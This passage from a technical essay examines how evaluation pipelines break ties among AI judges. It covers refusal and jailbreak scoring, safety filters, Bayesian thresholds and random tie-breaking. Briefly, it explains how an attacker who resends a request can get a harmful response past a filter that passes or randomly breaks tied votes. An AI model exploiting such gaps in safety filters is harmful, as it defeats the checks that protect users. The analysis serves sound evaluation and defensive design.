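The first three pairs produce the unfavorable label if "yes" is the desired answer, and the next two produce the favorable one. A developer who renames "fail" and "pass" to "incorrect" and "correct" reverses the result of every tie without changing what the judges are asked. The last row shows the three-way split from the first section (one "pass", one "fail" and one "cannot assess"), which results in "cannot assess". That may be reasonable, but it also depends on the wording, since the same votes would produce "fail" if the third label were "unclear".

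With True and False labels, the wording of the question determines how a tie counts, as it did with the zero-biased gate. Suppose that four judges review an AI system's responses to 1,000 harmful requests. A majority finds that it complied with 300 requests and refused 600, and the judges split two to two on the other 100. An alphabetical rule returns False for each tie. If the developer asks "Did it comply?", the ties count as refusals and the compliance rate is 30%. If the developer asks "Did it refuse?", only 600 responses count as refusals, which implies a compliance rate of 40%. Vally's default threshold would reverse the two figures, because it passes ties.

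An alphabetical rule therefore counts ties as refusals for the first question but not for the second. A reader of a published refusal rate would need to know the question's wording, the labels and the tie rule to tell how ties were counted.

Some developers deliberately break ties in favor of the more cautious verdict. In ai_jury, a small open-source tool whose AI reviewers vote on proposed software changes, the strictest of the tied verdicts wins. "Request changes" beats "comment", which beats "approve", whereas an alphabetical rule would favor "approve".

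Refusals can also become zeros without a vote. Inspect has a label, NOANSWER, for when the system under test produces nothing to grade, such as an empty response or a refusal that the scorer detects. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect by default gives this label a value of 0.0 and keeps the item in the average, as if the answer were wrong. A tie among graders by default gets no value and is left out of the average.

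When a developer runs each item several times, Inspect's default averaging converts NOANSWER to 0.0 before it calculates the metrics. Someone who sees only the zeros cannot tell a refusal from a wrong answer or from a tie that another tool recorded as a fail. The scores for individual runs keep the original label and any reason the scorer recorded for it.

Giving a refusal a value of zero also makes little sense in a test where refusing is the right response. Inspect lets the developer decide what counts as correct. In a UK AISI example that tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, the grader's instructions are to mark a response CORRECT if it is not sycophantic. A developer who tests harmful requests can likewise define a refusal as CORRECT, so that the grader's verdict on a refusal has a value of 1.

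## When a default toward refusal, failure or zero is justified

To choose a default rather than accept the one already in the code, a developer needs to know how likely each label is to be correct when the panel splits and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Call the two labels 1 and 0. A false positive means returning 1 when the correct label is 0, at a cost of C_FP. A false negative means returning 0 when the correct label is 1, at a cost of C_FN. If q is the probability that a tied item's correct label is 1, returning 1 costs (1 − q) × C_FP on average and returning 0 costs q × C_FN. Returning 1 is therefore cheaper when

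q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With equal costs the threshold is 50%. If a false positive costs nine times as much as a false negative, it is 90%.

The value of q depends on the prior, π, which is the share of all items whose correct label is 1, and on how often judges split on each kind of item. Suppose 2m judges vote independently. Each votes 1 with probability a if the correct label is 1, and votes 0 with probability b if the correct label is 0. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after a tie:

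q / (1 − q) = π / (1 − π) × [a(1 − a) / (b(1 − b))]^m

If the judges are equally accurate on both kinds of item, then a equals b, so the bracket equals 1 and q equals π. The votes cancel, leaving only the prior, as in Massey's decoder. For example, if an AI system gets 70% of claims like the EBITDA one right, a tied claim is 70% likely to be right. "Pass" is then the better default unless a wrong pass is more than 2.3 times as harmful as a wrong fail.

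This result holds only if the judges are equally reliable. If a judge with 90% accuracy disagrees with one with 70% accuracy, and both labels are equally common, the better judge is right 79% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, uses judges' accuracy to break ties. Its 21 judges choose among three labels, and a tie goes to the label chosen by the most accurate of the tied judges. Well under 1% of its items tie, so the rule barely affects overall accuracy.

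The prior among tied items can also differ from the prior among all items, because ties are more common on hard items. Suppose that in the earlier mixture of easy items and toss-ups, 90% of the easy items and half of the toss-ups deserve a pass, or 82% overall. Among items on which two judges tie, only 67% deserve a pass, and among items on which ten judges tie, about 50% do. Labeling a sample of tied items by hand gives a better estimate of the prior for ties than the overall pass rate does.

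### Judges that approve too easily

AI judges often have very different error rates on good and bad work. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). Fourteen language models wrote feedback on each of 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. One of the six already had labels, and labeling the other five took about 200 hours.

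Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

With judges like these, a tie is evidence that the feedback is invalid. If a = 0.96, b = 0.25, the prior probability of validity is 90% and the judges err independently, two judges split on 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7% of valid items and 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of invalid ones. A tie therefore lowers the odds that an item is valid from 9:1 to 9 × 0.077 / 0.375, or about 1.84:1. The table shows the chance that a tied item is valid for three kinds of judge.

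| Valid items accepted | Invalid items caught | After a 1–1 tie | After a 2–2 tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 83.8% | 53.5% | 83% | 73% |
| 96% | 25% | 65% | 27% |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the better default for the most lenient judges in the table is "valid" on a one–one tie and "invalid" on a two–two tie. A "valid" vote from such a judge is weak evidence because the judge also accepts three-quarters of invalid items. It multiplies the odds of validity by only 0.96 / 0.75 = 1.28, while an "invalid" vote multiplies them by 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16, which is enough to outweigh seven "valid" votes.

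Half of the votes is then the wrong threshold, whatever the tie rule. With 14 such judges and the same assumptions, an item with two "invalid" votes is 82% likely to be valid, but an item with three is only 36% likely. The verdict with the lower expected loss therefore changes from "valid" to "invalid" at three "invalid" votes, well below the seven that would make a tie.

Jain and colleagues arrived at a similar cut-off by experiment. They used each voting rule to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid, then compared the estimates with human labels. A simple majority required eight "valid" votes out of 14, so a seven–seven split counted as invalid. Even with that strict tie rule, the majority caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. They then tried a "minority veto", which marks feedback as invalid if at least four judges reject it. The veto caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5%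 of the valid feedback. Its worst estimate of the valid share was off by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority. They needed human labels to find that four worked best, so it may not be the best number for another task.

The 4.8-point figure comes from data in which many unreadable verdicts had been repaired. In the original data, where 9.7% of verdicts were missing, the majority's worst error was 14.8 points. A rule that counts "valid" votes treats a missing vote as a rejection. Suppose nine judges accept an item, two reject it and three return nothing readable. A rule that needs ten "valid" votes marks the item invalid, whereas the veto accepts it because only two judges objected.

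The independence assumption is wrong for invalid feedback. If each judge independently missed 75% of invalid items, about 1.8% of those items would be missed by all 14 judges, but in the study 26% were. The assumption fits valid feedback much better. It predicts that all 14 judges would accept the same 56% of valid items, and in the study they unanimously accepted about 58%.

When judges miss the same invalid items, they split on fewer of them, so a one–one tie is weaker evidence of a problem than the table suggests. If errors on invalid items had a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured on a different task, a tied item would have a 75% chance of being valid instead of 65%. Neither a tie rule nor a veto can catch invalid items that every judge accepts.

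### Blocking a response on a tie

A developer can also place a panel between a model and its users to block harmful responses. If 1 means "safe to send", C_FP is the cost of sending a harmful response and C_FN is the cost of blocking a harmless one. A much higher C_FP than C_FN favors blocking on a tie, but the choice also depends on how rare harmful responses are.

If sending a harmful response is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the panel should send a tied response only when it is more than 95.2% likely to be safe. If 99% of responses are safe and the judges are equally accurate on safe and harmful responses, a tied response is still 99% likely to be safe, so the panel should send it. Blocking tied responses would then be better only if sending a harmful response were more than 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

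If 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful and four judges are each right 80% of the time, the panel ties on about 15 harmful responses and 1,521 harmless ones. Blocking every tied response stops the harmful ones but annoys the people who would have received the harmless ones.

Blocking on a tie is easier to justify when the judges are lenient. If they pass 96% of safe responses but flag only 25% of harmful ones, a one–one tie leaves a 95.3% chance that the response is safe, almost exactly the threshold for blocking. A two–two tie leaves 80.6%, so blocking is clearly the better choice. Blocking also makes more sense if the panel sees only responses that an earlier check has flagged, because a larger share of those are harmful.

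Attackers who can try repeatedly are another reason to block on a tie. The four judges let a harmful response through 18.1% of the time if ties pass and 2.7% of the time if ties block. If an attacker submits ten such responses and the panel's verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 86% if ties pass and 24% if they block. Repeated attempts at the same request tend to produce correlated verdicts, so the real chances are probably lower. An estimate based on a single response still understates the harm if the same person can keep trying.

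### The rule that a tied motion fails

Legislatures and committees often default to "no" when a vote is tied. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a meeting manual used by many American organizations, an ordinary motion needs more than half of the votes cast, so a tied motion fails. The usual justification is that a group should not change anything unless more members want the change than oppose it. In Britain's House of Commons, the Speaker breaks ties on a similar principle, voting to continue debate where possible and otherwise to leave things as they are.

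The rule preserves the existing state of affairs, whether that requires a "yes" or a "no". Under Robert's Rules, when a member appeals a chair's ruling, the meeting votes on whether to sustain it, and a tie counts as a "yes".

The same reasoning applies when a panel's positive verdict would change something. If four AI reviewers split two to two on whether to accept a change to a program, rejecting it leaves the working code as it is, and the programmer can revise the change and resubmit it. If annotators split on whether to correct an existing label, the same reasoning favors keeping the old one. Refusal also suits a tied vote on an AI agent's request to delete files, since someone can still approve the deletion later but may be unable to undo it.

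The argument is weaker for refusals. A chat model normally answers unless a filter intervenes, so blocking the answer is the change, and the parliamentary principle would favor sending it. A developer could instead treat giving out any information as the change, because nobody can take it back, and the principle would then favor refusing. Choosing between these descriptions requires the same judgment as before about how harmful each mistake would be. Grading has no status quo for a "fail" to preserve, because the response has neither passed nor failed before the panel votes on the EBITDA claim.

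### Ties in a measured rate

A benchmark uses verdicts to estimate a rate, such as the share of responses that pass. Here a default that is sensible for each item can still distort the result. Four independent judges with 80% accuracy give an item the correct majority 81.9% of the time, tie 15.4% of the time and give it the wrong majority 2.7% of the time. If half of the items truly deserve a 1 and ties become 0, the measured rate is

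0.5 × 81.9% + 0.5 × 2.7% = 42.3%.

If ties count as 1, the measured rate is 57.7%. Breaking ties with a fair coin gives 50%, because the two kinds of mistake balance when, and only when, the labels are equally common.

| True rate | Ties become 0 | Ties become 1 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 50% | 42.3% | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 74.0% | 89.4% | 81.7% |

When the true rate of positives is 10%, counting ties as 0 gives the estimate closest to the true rate. The panel wrongly labels 2.7% of the negative items as 1, which adds 2.4 percentage points to the estimate, and misses 18.1% of the positive items, which subtracts 1.8 points.

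The prior rule from the start of this section scores ties as 0 for a system with a low pass rate and 1 for a system with a high one. This minimizes mistakes on individual items but exaggerates differences between systems. Suppose two systems have true pass rates of 40% and 60%. If ties fail for the weaker system and pass for the stronger one, the measured pass rates are 34.4% and 65.6%, a gap of 31 points instead of 20. If ties fail for both, the gap is 16 points. A fixed default still keeps the systems in the right order, provided that the judges are equally accurate on both.

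A developer who knows the panel's error rates can correct the measured rate afterward. If the panel returns 1 on a share s of the true positives and on a share f of the true negatives, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

For the panel above, with ties sent to 0, the correction gives (42.3 − 2.7) / (81.9 − 2.7) = 50%, which is the true rate. Jain and colleagues developed a more elaborate version that jointly estimates each judge's two error rates and each model's share of valid feedback. With human labels for the feedback of five models, its estimate of a sixth model's share was off by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the worst case. Such a correction matters more than the tie rule, but it works only if the judges' error rates are about the same on the new system as on the labeled data.

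### What "tie means refusal" does to safety scores

Developers measure refusals for two opposite purposes. In a jailbreak test, a tester uses manipulative prompts to try to get a model to comply with harmful requests, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. In an over-refusal test, the tester counts how many harmless requests the model refuses.

Suppose a model complies with 50% of the harmful requests and refuses 10% of the harmless ones, and the same four judges label the responses. If ties count as refusals, the measured attack success rate is 42.3% and the over-refusal rate is 26.0%. If ties count as compliance, the rates are 57.7% and 10.6%. Counting ties as refusals makes the model look safer in the jailbreak test and less useful in the over-refusal test. Someone mainly worried about overlooking a vulnerability should count ties as compliance in the jailbreak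 test, even though "refusal" sounds like the cautious label.

Small checks against human labels suggest that AI judges already report too many refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a panel of three judges that labels a response a refusal if at least two of them do. On 50 responses, the panel disagreed with the majority of three human annotators five times, and each time the panel labeled the response a refusal and the human majority did not. In three of the five, the safety classifier WildGuard voted "non-refusal" and the other two judges outvoted it.

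The result was similar in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), where one of the researchers labeled 100 responses, chosen mostly from cases where judges were likely to err. The two AI judges disagreed with each other on 11, and the researchers left those out of the agreement figure. The judges' shared label differed from the human label on eight of the remaining 89. In seven of those eight, the judges labeled the response a refusal or partial refusal and the human labeled it compliance.

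Judges who rarely miss a refusal but often label other responses as refusals have the opposite bias to Jain and colleagues' lenient judges. When such judges split, the "non-refusal" votes are stronger evidence, so "complied" is the better default unless refusals are much more common than compliance. Counting ties as refusals would add to the judges' existing excess of refusal labels.

The tie rule often affects the measured success rate less than the scoring method does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that put harmful requests into languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when they searched the responses for keywords, but 2.7% when an AI judge scored them with detailed instructions. By comparison, the choice of tie rule for the four judges above could change a rate by at most 15.4 points.

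### Strictest label wins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 protein-design requests to 19 models, five times each. Three AI judges rated most of the responses on a five-step scale: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive. Each of these responses received the label most judges chose. If all three disagreed, the paper's stated rule was to use the most restrictive of their labels, with "non-responsive" counted as the most restrictive of all.

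All three judges disagreed on 257 of 12,684 responses, or 2.0%. Weidener and colleagues note that 256 of these received one of the last three labels, and conclude that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal. But the tie rule alone would produce that result. Any three different labels on this scale must include at least one of the last three, and the rule assigns the strictest label chosen. If the judges choose compliance, partial compliance and indirect refusal, the response is labelled an indirect refusal, although two judges thought it gave at least some help.

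The rule can also lower the refusal rate. The benchmark's main results count direct and indirect refusals, which make up 30.2% of responses, but not non-responsive ones. If a response gets one vote each for direct refusal, indirect refusal and non-responsive, the rule records it as non-responsive, so it isn't counted as a refusal even though two of the three votes were for refusal. The rule affects only 2.0% of responses, so neither effect can change the overall rate by much.

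Weidener and colleagues used only two judges for one NVIDIA model because one of the usual three was also an NVIDIA model. Under the same rule, the stricter verdict would decide every disagreement. The model refused only 0.4% of the benign requests, so the rule can't have inflated that figure much.

A faulty judge can do more damage. In a follow-up experiment with different system prompts, the general instructions that a model receives before a request, one judge labeled 58.1% of the responses non-responsive, while the other two did so for 17.3% and 10.5%. Many of these responses were long and detailed, but the judge had failed to classify them. Because its failures carried the strictest label, that label won every three-way split in which the judge failed, and needed only one other judge's vote for a majority. With non-responsive answers counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse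 93.3% of requests when it had no system prompt. Without them, the figure was 15.0%, which is the one Weidener and colleagues reported. A rule that breaks ties with the strictest label therefore needs a separate label for a judge's failures.

### "Conservative" in opposite directions

Some researchers who label harmful content break ties toward the harmful label, and others toward the harmless one. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur et al., 2026), annotators labeled 2,396 song segments of about 30 seconds as toxic or non-toxic. Four annotators each labeled the same 158 segments, and two–two ties became "toxic" as the "more conservative outcome". Severity ties went to the higher level. A fixed order of annotators settled ties on sentiment, where neither answer is safer.

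About 29% of the segments were toxic. If the annotators were equally accurate on toxic and harmless segments, "toxic" would be the better default for ties only if missing a toxic segment were at least 2.4 times as bad as mislabeling a harmless one. The rule had little effect on the published total, because the annotators' agreement score implies that at most 41 segments (1.7% of the dataset) could have tied.

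Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, made the opposite choice and also called it conservative. They studied deepfakes, which are videos with AI-altered sound or pictures. Ten online workers judged each of 96 videos, and a five–five tie counted as "authentic" to limit false alarms. The videos came from two collections, each with 12 authentic and 36 manipulated ones. The majority vote wrongly flagged 8.3% of the authentic videos in each collection. It missed 72.2% of the manipulated videos in the first collection and 44.4% in the second.

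Most of those misses came from the workers' judgments, not the tie rule. In the first collection, individual workers called manipulated videos authentic 54.7% of the time and authentic videos manipulated 22.5% of the time. If they erred independently, five–five ties would occur on about 24% of manipulated videos and 4% of authentic ones. In a sample with three manipulated videos for every authentic one, about 95% of tied videos would then be manipulated, so "manipulated" would be the more accurate default. On a platform where one video in a hundred is manipulated, only about 6% of tied videos would be manipulated. Defaulting to "authentic" therefore suits a realistic stream of videos much better than it suits the test sample.

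Both rules have been applied to the same large set of online comments. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, released the comments for a 2019 competition and scored each one by the fraction of raters who considered it toxic. According to *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), the competition counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, a version with ten annotators per comment, follows that rule, so a five–five split counts as toxic. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) counts only scores above 0.5 as toxic, which makes the same split non-toxic.

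Only about 8% of the comments in the Hugging Face version are toxic. If a tie gave no evidence either way, calling a tied comment toxic would make sense only if missing a toxic comment were more than 11.5 times as bad as wrongly calling a comment toxic. But for a subjective quality such as toxicity, the share of raters who object may be the closest thing to a correct label. A developer could then define a comment as toxic if at least half of readers object to it, and a five–five split would count as toxic without a tie-breaker.

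*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) explicitly defaults to zero when its committee of three AI judges ties. The committee answers yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether it follows a set of rules for behavior. The judges have weights of 6, 3 and 2, which the software multiplies by each judge's confidence, and "a weighted tie is negative". The researchers also use the positive share of the weighted vote in the overall score. That share is 0.5 on a tie, so a tied response gets half credit in the overall score but none in the yes-or-no result.

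Explicit tie rules seem to be rare in harm labeling, where many descriptions mention only a "majority vote". For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful reasoning by AI models, two groups of four annotators labeled sentences, discussed their disagreements and then settled the labels by majority vote. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, labels each conversation safe or unsafe by majority vote over at least three annotations. Conversations with four annotations can tie, and anyone who trains a filter on such labels needs to know whether ties were labeled safe or unsafe.

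## Breaking ties at random

The usual example of a majority function that breaks ties at random comes from biology. *Majority Rules with Random Tie-Breaking in Boolean Gene Regulatory Networks* (Chaouiya, Ourrad and Lima, 2013) models genes that switch one another on and off. At each step, the model sets every gene by a majority vote among its regulators, the genes that influence it. An activator counts as a vote for its own state, on or off, and a repressor counts as a vote for the opposite state. The vote can tie only when a gene has an even number of regulators.

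Earlier models often left a gene in its current state when its vote was tied, much as Massey's decoder kept the received bit. Chaouiya and colleagues instead choose the state at random, only when there is a tie, and the odds may be unequal.

For example, suppose a network has two genes, each of which activates both itself and the other. If both are on or both are off, they stay that way. If one is on and the other is off, each gene gets one vote for "on" and one for "off". Under the older rule, neither gene changes, so the network stays mixed forever. If a fair coin decides each gene's state instead, the network has a 50% chance at each step of reaching one of the two uniform states, and it takes two steps on average.

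The coin's weight also determines the logical rule for combining votes. If a tied gene always turns off, a gene with two activators needs both of them to be on (an AND rule). If it always turns on, one activator is enough (an OR rule). Similarly, with two judges, both must pass an item if ties fail, and one is enough if ties pass. A fair coin applies each rule half of the time.

Chaouiya and colleagues then revisited a published model of cell division in budding yeast. The model had 11 components and kept tied genes unchanged. Of its seven permanent states, one matched G1, the growth phase before a cell copies its DNA, and the other six had no biological meaning. When the researchers let tied genes change at random, none of the seven remained permanent.

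They also tried a version in which a missing regulator counts as a vote, as in the rule described above. In that version, only G1 could persist from one step to the next, but not permanently. To make it permanent, they had to remove one gene's inhibition of itself and add two activating links, which earlier biological data had suggested. Some of the model's stability had come from the old tie rule rather than from the known links between genes.

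Gene regulation is noisy, so two cells in the same state can develop differently, and a random update in a model represents that noise. Evaluations usually lack this justification. Whether a response calculates EBITDA for 2024 does not change from one run to the next, so a coin toss adds variation that is not in the response. Random tie-breaking in an evaluation therefore has to be justified by its effect on the results.

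### Why four judges and a coin are only as good as three

If judges are independent and equally accurate, a panel of 2m judges that breaks ties with a fair coin is exactly as accurate as a panel of 2m − 1 judges. The smaller panel always has a majority because its size is odd. Adding a judge can change the result only if that majority leads by one vote and the new judge sides with the minority, which creates a tie that is broken by the coin flip.

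Sometimes this spoils a right verdict. Of the original judges, m are right and m − 1 are wrong, and the new judge is wrong too. The probability is

C(2m − 1, m) p^m (1 − p)^(m − 1) × (1 − p),

and the coin turns the right verdict into a wrong one half of the time.

At other times it rescues a wrong verdict. Only m − 1 of the original judges are right, m are wrong, and the new judge is right. The probability is

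C(2m − 1, m − 1) p^(m − 1) (1 − p)^m × p,

and the coin corrects the verdict half of the time. Choosing which m of the 2m − 1 judges are right also settles which m − 1 are wrong, so C(2m − 1, m) equals C(2m − 1, m − 1). Both expressions therefore come to C(2m − 1, m) p^m (1 − p)^m, and the gains cancel the losses.

The table shows the result for judges who are each right 80% of the time.

| Judges | Right majority | Tie | Accuracy with a fair coin |
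|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | none | 80.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | none | 89.6% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 15.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | none | 94.2% |
| 6 | 90.1% | 8.2% | 94.2% |

When a developer breaks ties with a coin toss, adding a fourth judge to a panel of three improves accuracy only if the new judge is better than the others, as Ben-Yashar (2023) proves in *An application of simple majority rule to a group*. Adding a judge with 90% accuracy to three with 80% raises the panel's accuracy from 89.6% to 92.0%. Adding one with 70% accuracy lowers it to 87.2%, even though that judge is right more often than not.

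Authors usually state Condorcet's jury theorem for odd panels to avoid ties, but this result extends it to every panel size if a fair coin breaks ties. As Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, accuracy then never falls as the panel grows. It rises with every second judge and stays level in between. If ties count as errors instead, accuracy goes up and down. For example, adding a second judge cuts it from 80% to 64%, and adding a third raises it to 89.6%.

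The choice between these conventions affects one of the main figures in Sasahara and colleagues' paper, which compares how often a panel's majority is correct with how often users see at least two judges on each side. For judges with 70% accuracy, such splits become at least as common as correct verdicts at 14 judges if a coin flip breaks ties, but at 10 if ties count as errors.

Ben-Yashar gives a version of the theorem for judges who differ in accuracy, as real judges do. An even panel that breaks ties with a fair coin is as accurate, on average, as the panel that remains after dropping one member at random. For any set of votes, a label has the same chance of winning under both methods. If one label leads in an even panel, it leads by at least two votes, so it still leads after one judge leaves. If the vote is tied, removing a random judge gives each label an equal chance of winning, as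 the coin does.

Ben-Yashar assumes independent votes, but this argument works vote by vote and doesn't need that assumption, so it also holds for AI judges that make the same mistakes. It also explains why, in the earlier comparison of tools, random tie-breaking put the expected pass rate for Claude and Gemini halfway between their individual rates. Accuracy averages in the same way. If one of two judges is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, tossing a coin when they disagree gives 80%, while always following the better judge gives 90%.

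### What the coin buys and what it costs

Breaking ties with a fair coin removes the effect of the question's wording. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful requests with 100 ties, the alphabetical rule gave a compliance rate of 30% or 40%, depending on how the question was worded. With a coin, the expected rate is 35% for both wordings, and swapping the labels or reordering the judges does not change it.

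The measured rate can be wrong even when the tie-break treats both labels equally. At a true rate of 10%, four judges with 80% accuracy and a coin for ties would measure 18.3%. Three such judges never tie and would measure the same rate, so the excess comes from the judges' errors, and the coin does not change it.

For individual items, a coin flip is never more accurate than the better of the two fixed defaults. It is right on half of the ties, whereas a default is right on the share of ties where its label is correct. If 70% of tied claims should pass, four judges with 80% accuracy are right on 92.7% of claims when ties pass and on 89.6% when a coin flip breaks them. A coin flip is as accurate as the better default only when the labels are equally common among ties. It is a reasonable choice when a developer has no idea which label is more common, or doesn't want the tie rule to favor the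 answer they expect.

Randomness also makes results differ between runs. With T ties among N items, tossing a separate coin for each tie gives the pass rate a standard deviation of √T / (2N). Four judges at 80% accuracy tie on about 154 of 1,000 items, so the standard deviation is 0.6 percentage points. On a test of 100 items with 15 ties, it is about 2 points. When a developer compares two systems on such a test, the difference between their pass rates has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points from the coin tosses alone, even if every judge votes as before.

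The unfairness to single items can matter more than the noise. Two users who send identical requests may get different outcomes purely by chance. An attacker can exploit this by resending a request. If the judges split two to two on a harmful response every time and each attempt gets a new coin toss, the response has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. A rule that always blocks ties would block all five attempts.

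### Draws, seeds, hashes and expected scores

A developer can break ties at random in several ways, which differ in how easy the results are to reproduce. The simplest is to make a fresh draw for every tie, but then nobody can repeat the run exactly, and a change in the score may come from the system under test or from the random draws.

A seed, which is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, solves part of this problem because the same seed and the same data give the same result. But most programs take draws from the sequence in order. If someone sorts the items differently, or one judge changes its vote and creates an extra tie near the start, every later tie may get a different draw. Developers can also try several seeds and report the best score, so it is better to choose the seed before looking at any results.

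Hashing each item avoids the dependence on order. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number that looks arbitrary but is always the same for that text. The pipeline could hash a tied item's identifier and pass the item if the number is even. Snorkel's "random" option also uses a hash.

Breaking ties with a hash makes the result reproducible, but it still depends on luck. If the hash happens to pass 11 of 15 tied items, it will pass the same 11 whenever they tie, and the pass rate on a 100-item test will stay 3.5 points above its expected value. If the hash is computed from the response's text, an attacker can also get another chance at passing by changing the wording.

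For an average score, there is no need to toss a coin at all. The developer can give each tied item the mean of the scores it would get under each tied answer:

expected score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_t) / t,

where t is the number of tied answers and s₁ to s_t are their scores. A pass/fail tie gets 0.5. When nine judges split three ways among three labels, as Kohli's did on a few items, a test of the panel's accuracy would give it one-third of a point. The total is exactly what the coin would produce on average over endless reruns, with no added noise. For the 1,000 harmful requests, it adds half of the 100 ties to the 300 clear cases of compliance, which gives 350 every time.

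Any later step has to keep the fractions intact, unlike the Inspect metric that turned half credit into a full pass. Developers also need to take more care with scores that are not simple averages. Suppose a response passes only if all its claims pass, and two claims are tied while the rest pass. If a separate coin flip settles each tie, the response passes a quarter of the time, so its expected score is 0.25, even though each tied claim is worth 0.5.

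A pipeline that has to return a single verdict still needs a random draw or some other tie rule. For example, a filter must either send a response or block it, and an expected score doesn't determine which.

### A forecasting panel with many ties

Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, tested whether any simple tie rule does better than chance. They had 25 language models predict events that happened after the models' training data ended. They grouped models that reasoned alike into clusters, then formed panels from the clusters. In the panels used to compare tie rules, each cluster's models first settled on one answer, and the panel then chose among the clusters' answers.

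Ties were common because many questions asked for a set of items or a ranked list. Two models rarely give the same list, so the panel chose the answer most similar, on average, to all the others. When there are only two answers, their similarity scores are equal, so they always tie. The share of tied decisions ranged from 22.3% on the simplest questions to 80.6% on the hardest.

A tie could occur within a cluster or between clusters, so Chetlapalli and colleagues tested pairs of rules, one for each stage. Rules for ties within a cluster included taking the alphabetically first answer, passing on all the tied answers, and using the answer of the cluster's most typical model. One rule for ties between clusters was to choose the answer with more models behind it. They compared each pair's score with the exact expected score for random choice at both stages, which they calculated by going through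 every way the ties could be broken.

Any fixed rule will score somewhat above or below that expected value by luck. To measure this effect, the researchers generated 300 pairs of meaningless rules from hashes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the middle 90% of pairs changed the score by between −0.046 and +0.040, and the largest gain was 0.080.

The best real strategy gained only 0.019, and about 19% of the meaningless strategies did at least as well. Taking the alphabetically first answer at both stages lost 0.022, while taking the last gained 0.010. Chetlapalli and colleagues conclude that none of their rules selects better answers. They recommend reporting expected scores in published results and using a seeded random draw when a system must give one answer.

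The test could easily have missed a small improvement, because it used six overlapping panels on the same 100 questions and luck moved the scores so much. Unlike SynthAVE's tie rule, none of the rules tested used the models' past accuracy. The experiment gives little reason to prefer any of these rules to a coin flip, but better information about the judges could still help.

No rule was reliably better, but the choice of rule had a large effect on the scores. In the main comparison, a panel of three models scored 0.302 and all 25 models together scored 0.296. This difference of 0.006 is much smaller than the 0.052 by which the three-model panel's score could change depending on the tie rule. With two clusters instead of three, tie-breaking decided 72 of the 100 questions, and the score varied by 0.209 depending on the rule. The researchers chose three clusters partly for this reason, even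 though two clusters did better on their measure of cluster separation.

### A video benchmark with few ties

Tie rules made much less difference in *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about long videos. The researchers had one model answer each question several times, usually eight, and took a majority vote. On a tie, the answer that had appeared first won. Choosing at random among the tied answers instead changed the share of questions on which the vote came out as "A" by at most 0.57 percentage points across five benchmarks, or about three questions in a set of 500.

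This is partly because ties were rare, occurring on 4.0% of questions in one benchmark and 6.3% in another. A tie rule can't change the share of "A" answers by more than the share of questions that tie, and many ties in a multiple-choice test don't involve "A".

The "first appearance" rule is also close to a coin toss here. The votes are independent answers from the same model, so every order is equally likely. If "A" and "C" each receive four votes, the first vote is as likely to be "C" as "A". The rule works very differently with a fixed list of judges, as in Inspect's "mode" setting, because their order never changes.

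Accuracy was somewhat more sensitive. The study also had a second model watch the video and select one of the answers, to test whether this beat the vote. The weakest of these models trailed the vote by 7.1 points on one benchmark and 8.0 on another. The researchers recalculated its deficits with ties going to the answer that appeared first, then to the alphabetically first, then to the alphabetically last. The deficits changed by up to 1.23 points, but the vote was still more accurate in all 36 comparisons. The researchers therefore treat the vote's advantage as secure but avoid ranking models on differences smaller than about 1.2 points.

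## Withholding a verdict or calling another judge

A panel can also leave tied items undecided. Suppose four judges assess 100 responses. A majority passes 60 of them, a majority fails 25, and the judges split evenly on the other 15. The pass rate is 60% if ties count as fails, 75% if they count as passes, 67.5% if each tie earns half credit, and 70.6% (60 out of 85) if ties are dropped.

Dropping the ties gives the same pass rate as assuming that tied responses deserve to pass as often as the rest. Passing 70.6% of the 15 ties would add 10.6 passes to the 60, for a total of 70.6 out of 100.

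Inspect drops ties by default. UK AISI explains the rule with a run of four items. The system under test answers one correctly and one incorrectly, the scoring code crashes on the third, and the AI grader's reply to the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because only the first two items count in the denominator. It lists two scored items and one unscored item, and records the crash separately. For the 100 responses above, it would report an accuracy of 70.6%, with 85 items scored and 15 unscored.

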